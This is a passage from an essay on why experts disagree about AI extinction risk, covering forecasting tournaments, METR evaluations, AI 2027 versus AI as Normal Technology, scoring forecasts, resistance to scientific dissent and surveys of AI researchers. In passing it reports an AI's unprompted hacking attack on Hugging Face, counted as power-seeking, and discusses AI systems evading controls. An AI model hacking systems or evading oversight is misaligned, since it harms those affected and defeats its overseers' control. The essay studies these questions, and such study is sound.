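METR's findings were the best crux anyone identified for bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, given the aliases Blake, a sceptic whose forecast was 0.2 percent, and Yael, who was concerned and whose forecast was 22.9 percent. Yael would rise to 30.5 percent if METR found these abilities and fall to 19.4 percent if it did not, while Blake would stay at about 0.2 percent either way. The gap between them would be about 30 percentage points if METR found the abilities and about 19 if it did not. Blake gave the finding a 15 percent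 chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent, or 22 percent when combined using the geometric mean of the odds. On average, the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to between 21 and 22, removing only about 5 percent of their disagreement.

The METR question would also work mainly by reassuring the concerned, through years of progress without the three abilities it covers. Most participants thought METR would probably not find those abilities by 2030. The sceptics would multiply their estimate by ten if METR did find them, but they thought this very unlikely. They wanted demonstrations rather than theory. The attack on Hugging Face was a partial demonstration, but it does not by itself show all three abilities.

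Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. The concerned participants would cut their estimate from 25 percent to 6 percent if alignment researchers became much less worried, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Both groups were deferring to peers they trusted, which is reasonable if those peers would change their minds only in response to good evidence. But the groups trusted different people, so an expert's change of mind could widen the gap between their estimates.

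People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. The organisers asked participants how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants' median answer was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought, but 17 percent when they were asked again and given about an hour. The second figure is lower than the group's estimate without any such disaster. Concerned participants also often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later changed them because of policy news.

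### The disagreements that remained

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies would restrict dangerous systems. Concerned participants thought AI would speed up its own development and could act in the world through people or computer networks, without robots.

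The sceptics and the concerned came closer to agreement when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of at least one such outcome in the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40 percent. For the period before 2100, they gave 7.6 and 35 percent respectively. Some sceptics objected to being thought unconcerned. One said that a 1 percent risk was high, and another said that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

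One participant noticed that the two groups also started from opposite defaults. Sceptics listed what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed what must go right for it to survive. If a list has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole list comes true about 3 percent of the time. Extinction would then be about 3 percent likely using the sceptics' list and 97 percent likely using the concerned participants' list. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so the argument should be about which list describes the situation.

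The main question's wording probably exaggerated the gap for some people. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary of the project commented that his views were close to the concerned group's on most questions, but that he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. He therefore found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading.

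### What the small movement can tell us

If the two sides had treated each other as peers, their medians should have converged, perhaps near 12.6 percent or 1.8 percent. They did not, but this doesn't prove that participants were stubborn, because a participant could listen carefully, describe the other side's argument accurately and still find it weak. Both sides got a hearing and a reasoned reply.

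The project is also poor evidence that experts in general cannot persuade each other. The organisers selected people who disagreed strongly and could defend their positions, which left out people in the middle, who may be easier to persuade. Each group had only 11 members, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped to choose the concerned ones, so we can't infer from their median what most safety researchers think. No comparison group followed the news for two months without debating, so we can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of GPT-4.

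Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against ignorance and misunderstanding as causes of the disagreement as "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and the concerned participants spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics did. Still, anyone who says the other side would agree if it heard the arguments has to explain why 80 hours were not enough to produce agreement.

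### Tracing disagreements through public arguments

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, without bringing the speakers together. They first posted the study in December 2025 and later revised it to cover episodes up to March 2026. Language models broke down each guest's statements about AI into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Two models did each task separately, a third combined their work, and human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

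The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted. Causal claims accounted for 40 percent of the basic conflicts, forecasts for 26 percent, and values for only 11 percent. Current facts made up 39 percent of the guests' premises but only 19 percent of the conflicts.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with a countermeasure for each new threat. For example, an AI that tried to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. Yampolskiy compares permanently controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine and says that humanity would get no second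 chance after a failure.

Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, although the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. One guest said that companions measurably reduce loneliness. Another did not dispute the measurements but thought real human contact was better.

The results agree with the 2023 project, which is encouraging because the methods differ so much. But podcast guests often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer about 43 percent of the value premises. The researchers also compared arguments only within a topic. They never paired someone who worries about extinction with someone who thinks job losses deserve more attention, so their method could not detect the dispute over priorities, where values probably matter most.

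### A joint statement by two opposing camps

Evidence can settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, provided that the two sides expect to see different things. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. The two works describe very different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed why it was hard to find a middle ground in a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology.

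Some of these authors met at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who was also there, then drafted a list of points on which they agreed, and both teams rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that November.

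The statement has 11 points, several of which were concessions by one side. The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone built and deployed such systems within the next decade, the consequences would not be normal at all. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought AI might match the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

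They also agreed on a good deal of policy. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems control anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors, and whistleblowers should have better protection. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. Both sides thought it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in AI in secret, although only *AI 2027* predicts such rapid advances.

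The questions they left open are mostly about the period after 2029. *AI 2027* predicts that automated AI research will produce an explosion of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world experience would still slow progress, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also think other methods can provide much of the needed control if alignment fails, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that those methods will stop working as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

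This was smaller and more voluntary than the 2023 project, and people who volunteer to look for agreement are more likely to find it. It was still useful, because policymakers can adopt the shared proposals without deciding who is right about 2035. But the agreement makes the larger dispute harder to settle. Both sides' theories predict much the same events until 2029, so events before then will provide little evidence about which theory is true.

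### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters can be held to account once the answers to their questions are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If METR finds the three dangerous abilities by 2030, a sceptic who said 1 percent will score 0.98 and a concerned participant who said 25 percent will score 0.56. If it does not, the sceptic will score 0.0001 and the concerned participant 0.06. One result proves little, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

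The sceptical forecasters have a poor record on the speed of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models did much better than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yet superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, that had answers by mid-2025.

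Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote this year, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests named in the joint statement, consists of unfamiliar environments that people can solve without instructions. The best model scored about 0.5 percent in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with memory features that OpenAI designed.

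*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake. It forecast that coding agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but GPT-5 scored about 75 percent that August. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen put their median dates for strong AGI at 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint statement, they had moved those dates to 2030, 2035 and 2033, partly because of events and partly because they had improved their forecasting model.

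The scenario's fastest changes were due in 2027, so it is too early for a final score. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 percent in February. The rise is steep, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the scenario depends on AI doing all of this work.

Even a perfect forecast of an AI's benchmark scores can be less important than it seems, because the benchmark may be a poor test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI can do very well on SWE-bench without being able to replace a software engineer. OpenAI gave up on the test in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Its auditors had found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the hardest problems had faulty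 checks that rejected correct answers.

### Why a good record on capability does not settle the risk of extinction

Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve may still be wrong about how dangerous it will be, and the participants in the 2023 project disagreed mostly about the danger. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90 percent likely by 2100. If its arrival by then were certain and nothing else changed, the sceptics' final estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.12 percent to about 0.13 percent, and the concerned group's from 20 percent to about 23 percent.

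Even an event that the sceptics thought unlikely may barely change their view of the risk. They gave a 5 percent chance that a developer would try to disable its own AI system after it sought power, and the question counts unprompted hacking as seeking power. The attack on Hugging Face therefore meets part of the condition, and a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's response meets the rest. If it does, the concerned participants made the better forecast. But the sceptics had already said that such an event would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

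An observation should multiply someone's odds between two theories by the ratio of how likely it was under each. Suppose AI had an 80 percent chance of mastering a certain test by 2028 if it will eventually cause a catastrophe, and a 70 percent chance if it will not. Seeing it master the test by then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 80/70, or about 1.14, which would raise someone's estimate from 1.8 percent to about 2.1 percent.

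Nobody can score the extinction forecasts in time for the results to be useful. If humanity survives until 2100, a person who said 0.1 percent will score better than one who said 25 percent, but survival would also be the likely outcome if the risk really were 25 percent. Nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity does not survive. Forecasts about how AI systems behave as they become more capable, such as how often they evade controls when they have the chance, would be more useful because the two sides may expect different answers well before a catastrophe. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, the two groups that wrote it were still working together on measures that could show early which of their two futures was coming.

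## How research fields have treated dissenters

We can't check a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, but many older scientific disputes have been settled, so we can look at how scientists treated colleagues who turned out to be right. The sociologist Bernard Barber studied this in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961). Historians had written a great deal about opposition to new ideas from churches and governments, but Barber thought they had neglected opposition from scientists themselves.

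### Why scientists resist discoveries

Barber found that scientists may resist a discovery because it contradicts a theory they hold or offends their ideas about method. Lord Kelvin could not accept Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism because he could not make a mechanical model of it. Barber also found that rank matters. When a paper by Lord Rayleigh lost its author's name, a committee of the British Association turned it down as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Doctors were slow to listen to Louis Pasteur partly because he was a chemist.

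Barber's cases show that scientists sometimes reject true ideas for bad reasons, but not how often, because he chose discoveries that later succeeded. Suppose unorthodox scientists make 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true, and their colleagues reject 30 percent of the true claims and 90 percent of the false ones. The colleagues would then reject 15 true claims and 855 false ones. A historian could write a whole article about the 15 mistakes, even though more than 98 percent of the rejections were correct.

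### What happens when a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck, whom Barber quotes, said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a younger generation grows up with it. Lecture slides on Barber's subject, *obstructions to new ideas*, suggest that this might happen because a scientist's view of the field matures by about age 30, much as a first language does, and later ideas that fall outside it seem foreign.

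Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested Planck's remark in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Of the nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists on their list, 452 had died while still active. They used an algorithm that identifies related articles to define the small subfields where each had worked, and compared these with similar subfields where the eminent scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published much less in the subfield, while other scientists published about 8 percent more. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Many came from people who were new to the subfield and built on different earlier work.

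Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on grant panels when they died, so most were probably not blocking their rivals directly. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader in his own subject. They were also less likely to enter the subject where the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled resources. A field can therefore lose rival research even if nobody punishes dissenters. Some of this deference may be sensible, since a star usually knows the subject better than a newcomer, but the newcomers' high citation counts suggest that it also delayed good ideas.

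### How often papers state disagreement

If scientists hesitate to challenge one another, their papers should contain few open disagreements. For *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021), Lamers, Boyack and colleagues searched about 118 million sentences that cite other work, from nearly 3.9 million articles published between 2000 and 2015. They looked for terms such as "controversy", "contradict" and "refute", alone or close to words such as "results" and "theory". To find out which searches worked, pairs of coders read more than 3,000 of the sentences and judged whether each expressed a real disagreement. The researchers counted papers that contradict an earlier finding and papers that report a controversy between other researchers.

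Disagreement was most common in the social sciences and humanities, at roughly 0.6 percent of citing sentences, and least common in mathematics and computer science, at about 0.06 percent. A machine-learning researcher who thinks a rival's method is inferior usually beats it on a shared benchmark and has no need to write "contrary to", so the tenfold gap does not show that computer scientists are less tolerant of dissent or less inclined to disagree. The articles also came only from Elsevier journals, whereas AI researchers publish mainly at conferences.

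The amount of disagreement counted also depends on how it is defined. Lamers and colleagues cite a study by Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, who sorted over 750,000 references from papers in the *Journal of Immunology* and classed about 2 percent as negative. Such counts are better for comparing similar fields, or the same field over time, than for deciding whether a field has enough dissent. They also omit disagreements that were never published.

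### Whether reviewers favour results they agree with

Journals ask other researchers to review a paper before they publish it, so biased reviewers could keep contrary findings out. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested this with a paper about an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them less interested once the rewards stop. Behaviourist psychologists, who relied heavily on rewards, mostly denied that it does. He sent the paper to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal and got 67 reviews. The introduction and methods were the same in every copy, but the results differed. He turned a welcome result into an unwelcome one by swapping the labels on two curves.

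By accident, every copy also contained an error. The paper described dividing eight children into groups of three. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the proportion of reviewers who noticed the error.

| Results in the paper | Rating of methods | Recommendation | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted behaviourism | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
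| Left out | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous, with a favourable interpretation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous, with an unfavourable interpretation | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

One reviewer called the welcome version "a very fine study", while a reviewer of the unwelcome version found so many problems that it was hard to know where to begin.

A reviewer with good evidence for a theory has some reason to be more suspicious of results against it. But if reviewers always caught flaws at these rates, a reviewer would miss the flaw in 75 of every 100 flawed papers supporting the theory, but in only 29 of every 100 against it. The published evidence would then favour the theory even if researchers on both sides were equally careless.

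Only 12 people reviewed the welcome version and 14 the unwelcome one, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Later experiments have mostly tested a different bias, the preference for studies that find an effect over those that find none. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two medical journals. The reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with a positive result, gave its methods higher scores and detected fewer errors in it. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes more recent research that found this bias, but not a huge one.

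Mahoney also found that reviewers hardly agreed. They expected their recommendations to correlate at 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the actual correlation was 0.30. A dissenter whose paper is rejected once may have been unlucky in her reviewers. Mahoney suggested that reviewers could judge the question and methods before seeing the results. An AI conference could do this with safety evaluations by having reviewers approve the test before they know whether the model passed.

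### Self-censorship and well-meant censorship

Some dissent never reaches reviewers because researchers are afraid to write it up. Cory Clark and colleagues studied this in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024). They interviewed 41 professors in 2021 to identify taboo conclusions, then surveyed 470 about ten of them, mostly concerning sex, race and discrimination. For every conclusion, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others were completely certain that it was false.

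Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true also reported more self-censorship, so professors' public statements suggest more agreement than there is. Almost all the professors worried about social sanctions if they said what they believed. Tenured professors were as afraid as the others, even of being fired, although they are very hard to dismiss. Yet most professors opposed punishing colleagues over unwelcome conclusions. They may have feared a hostile minority, or they may have misjudged their colleagues. The survey relied on self-reports, and professors who felt silenced may have been more likely to respond.

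In *Prosocial Motives Underlie Scientific Censorship by Scientists* (2023), Clark and colleagues argued that scientists who censor research usually mean well and want to protect themselves, spare a colleague trouble or prevent harm to vulnerable people. They define censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than poor scientific quality. The article is mostly an argument and a plan for research, and does not measure how common each motive is.

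People in AI debates might suppress results or views with good motives. A safety researcher might withhold a reassuring result because she fears that politicians will relax. A critic of present-day harms might keep a talk on extinction out of a conference because he thinks it distracts people from victims who already exist. Both would leave their colleagues with a false picture of the evidence.

### Telling suppression from justified rejection

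The social scientist Brian Martin has spent decades collecting cases of scientists who got into trouble for criticising pesticides, nuclear power or water fluoridation. In the early 1970s Clyde Manwell, a professor of zoology at the University of Adelaide, wrote a letter to a newspaper criticising the state government's spraying against fruit flies. A senior colleague then tried to have him dismissed. Manwell kept his job after a dispute that lasted for years.

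Institutions in such cases nearly always give another reason, such as weak research or bad behaviour, so Martin proposes looking for a double standard. If colleagues with similar records who did not criticise anyone powerful are left alone, suppression becomes the more likely explanation. The test works well for dismissals and complaints, where the dissenter can be compared with other people, but it is harder to apply to a rejected paper, because no two papers are alike unless someone designs them to be, as Mahoney did.

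Jason Delborne studied the more difficult case of Ignacio Chapela. In 2001 Chapela and David Quist, both of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that DNA from genetically modified maize had got into traditional Mexican varieties and was scattering through their genomes. Critics argued that the apparent scattering was a laboratory artefact, and in 2002 the journal said that the evidence had not justified publication. Chapela had also opposed his college's research agreement with the biotechnology company Novartis. Berkeley refused him tenure in 2003 despite his department's support, then granted it in 2005 after protests.

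Delborne uses "impedance" for anything that hinders a contrary claim, and "suppression" only for impedance that is unfair by science's own standards. By this definition, the technical criticism of Chapela's paper was legitimate, even if some critics had an interest in the outcome, but people could reasonably suspect that the decision on his tenure was suppression. A dissenter can face both legitimate criticism and suppression, so whether Chapela was suppressed is a separate question from whether he was wrong.

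The review article *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* argues that conservative reviewers can keep errors out of science but can also hold up progress when they lose their objectivity. It quotes the botanist Edgar Anderson, who wrote that a scientist one jump ahead of his fellows becomes their leader, while one who is two jumps ahead looks like a screwball. Anderson may be right, but most people who look like screwballs are not ahead of their field.

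### The perceptron controversy

AI has its own famous case, in which the dissenters were right about a great deal and the critics were right as well. It concerns the perceptron, a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After each mistake, it adjusts the weights. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented it in 1958 with US Navy support, and newspapers promised machines that would walk, talk and be conscious.

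Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that simple perceptrons cannot do certain tasks. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the machine should output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on.

1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0.
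2. With one input on, the answer must be yes, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
3. With both on, the total is *a* + *b*. This is greater than 2*t*, and so also greater than *t*.

The perceptron therefore outputs yes when both inputs are on, which is wrong, and no choice of weights will help. A second layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are on, and a third can combine their outputs. But in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert had proved the limits of a single layer, but they offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and they wrote that other researchers should confirm or reject it.

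AI researchers soon treated the guess as if it had been proved. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) examines the account they came to accept, which was that *Perceptrons* had shown progress with neural networks to be impossible and the field had to abandon them. He argues that this account resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authorities and its own system for allocating money. Among specialists, the meaning of the proofs had remained open to interpretation.

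Neural-network research was already struggling before Minsky and Papert's book appeared, largely because of the training problem. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, describes how the controversy ended in three research groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved into signal processing, where single-layer methods were commercially useful. The group at the Stanford Research Institute took up symbolic AI and robotics. Rosenblatt turned largely to the biology of memory and died in 1971. The groups gave up neural-network research for different reasons, and Minsky and Papert's criticism was only one of these.

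A minority carried on, mostly outside AI. Teuvo Kohonen was an engineer in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima worked for a Japanese broadcaster, and Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson combined mathematics with psychology and the study of the brain. They could continue because the people who controlled AI funding did not control their funding. Hinton began his doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in the 1970s, against his supervisor's advice. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards through a network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. The method could train networks with several layers. Others had found versions of it earlier but attracted little notice. Researchers then rewrote the official history to acknowledge that the 1969 proofs had only ever covered simple perceptrons.

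Papert (1988) objected that the popular version of the story had become a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, in which he and Minsky were the villains who set out to kill the natural one. He admitted that some hostility lay behind the book, but said they had also wanted to stop people wasting money and effort on misleading applications. That worry was reasonable after the promises of 1958.

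It is hard to say how much the rejection slowed progress. In a discussion of *The perceptron controversy* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that useful networks would have needed more silicon than anyone could afford, so better treatment would not have produced them 20 years earlier. Funding might still have led to backpropagation sooner, since the calculation itself does not need a large computer.

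The case supports tolerance because keeping a few dozen researchers at work cost very little compared with what neural networks later made possible, and nobody in 1970 could have known which unfashionable approach would succeed. The formal models of scientific diversity predict this benefit. The case does not show that most outsiders are right. We remember the perceptron because it came back, while most abandoned approaches stayed abandoned. Being right once also does not guarantee being right again. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all persisted with neural networks when many colleagues thought the approach was a dead end, and they now disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.

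### How AI safety became a field

Research on AI safety also began as a minority interest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montréal, who says that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Safety researchers responded by building their own forums, training programmes and non-profits, and by finding their own donors.

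In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a discussion group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and gets her research from the same forums that persuaded her to take the job.

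Nobody in that story punishes a dissenter, but a student who found the group's arguments weak would probably have left before anyone counted her as a safety researcher. Those who stayed would then agree partly because people who disagreed had left. This happens in many fields, and a department that treats extinction as science fiction will lose students who take it seriously. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth, so their work doesn't show that it is more closed than others.

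A LessWrong user posted the paper's abstract and introduction to the forum, which is one of the places the paper describes. The post drew three comments. In one, a reader found the text hard to read, could not find its main point and wanted the abstract shortened or split into paragraphs. The user replied that somebody else had written it, and the third comment suggested minor formatting changes. Nobody discussed whether the paper was right. The paper got a hearing but not what Longino calls uptake, though a single thread is weak evidence and the abstract is indeed dense.

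Transformer reports that AI safety's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, including Transformer itself. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, even people who work on alignment professionally need the trust of existing members. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore their conferences and then rediscover their methods. The safety researchers reply that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, says that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere.

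Money can also restrict what people say in ordinary computer science. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can publish there. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A sceptic at a safety non-profit and a safety researcher at a company may therefore both be paid by people who would prefer a different result.

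The AI safety community is less uniform than its critics sometimes suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 safety experts about what they expected to happen and what mistakes their community had made. The interviewer told them to avoid deferring to other people's opinions, and they disagreed with one another more than he had expected.

Disagreement among colleagues does not replace outside checks. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study, and had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning. New papers can also rarely cite replications of their own findings.

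### How rarely safety and ethics researchers work together

Many of the researchers who put present harms first call their subject AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately ethics and safety researchers work. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set.

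In the network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. Random pairing would give about 51 percent, by a rough calculation from the researchers' figures, so chance alone does not explain the separation. The camps were also less connected through indirect links. Only 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the camp labels at random.

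However, 51 percent of the authors in the network did not clearly belong to either camp, because their papers contained keywords from both lists. A single stray keyword could be enough to make an author mixed. The percentages for the whole network and for each camp are consistent only if every collaboration counted was between authors labelled as safety or ethics, so the calculation must have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned them to a camp.

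Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the camps depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence comes from a few people writing a great many papers and would exist even in a field with no quarrel.

Co-authorship is decent evidence that two people can work together, but we can infer little from its absence about why they don't. They may not need each other's skills, for example if one studies the inner workings of a model and the other interviews people whom an algorithm has refused a loan. Citations are weak evidence of cooperation, because researchers can also cite rivals to attack them. Neither kind of data includes the papers that reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote, or the people who left. Roytburg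 and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the camps.

To detect intolerance, researchers need to compare how people treat similar work from different sides of a debate. The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, including reviews of many rejected papers, so researchers could check whether papers on extinction risk and papers on bias get different scores when their methods are similar. Better still, they could repeat Mahoney's experiment by sending safety and ethics reviewers the same evaluation of an AI model, with a reassuring result in half the copies and an alarming one in the rest.

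## What surveys of AI researchers show about the range of opinion

Most AI researchers have never published anything about extinction, so their papers and reviews reveal little about their views on it. Surveys can reach these people, but the best-known results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, half the respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable at 10 percent or more. In another, only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

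### The main surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project headed by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The third round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had 2,778 respondents and almost the same questions as the first two.

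A team at University College London (UCL) thought that AI Impacts was asking the wrong questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's own survey, which they emailed to 99,516 people who had written AI preprints (papers that researchers post online themselves). The survey included questions about benefits, harms and responsibility, and let people describe their greatest worry in their own words.

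*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field ran it during a fellowship at Cambridge to find out what separates people who fear advanced AI from people who don't. He mostly invited authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but also some doctoral students, personal contacts and AI safety researchers from his fellowship.

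| Survey | Date | People analysed | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third round | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, fourth round | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Existential risk 3.4%, malicious use 10.6% |
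| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | 10% | Whether technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed (78% in the paper's summary) |

### How the wording changes the picture

Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of eventually causing human extinction, and sees fake videos of politicians every day. Her estimate would match AI Impacts' 2024 median. If she told the UCL team that misinformation worried her most, they would count her among the 97 percent who did not name existential risk. She would probably also agree with Field's statement that technical researchers should be concerned. A colleague who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, but thought the risk deserved some people's time, might agree too.

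The results on extinction and on everyday worries are therefore compatible, as Portfolio also points out. AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 resembled the imaginary researcher. When they rated possible problems of the next 30 years, 83 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

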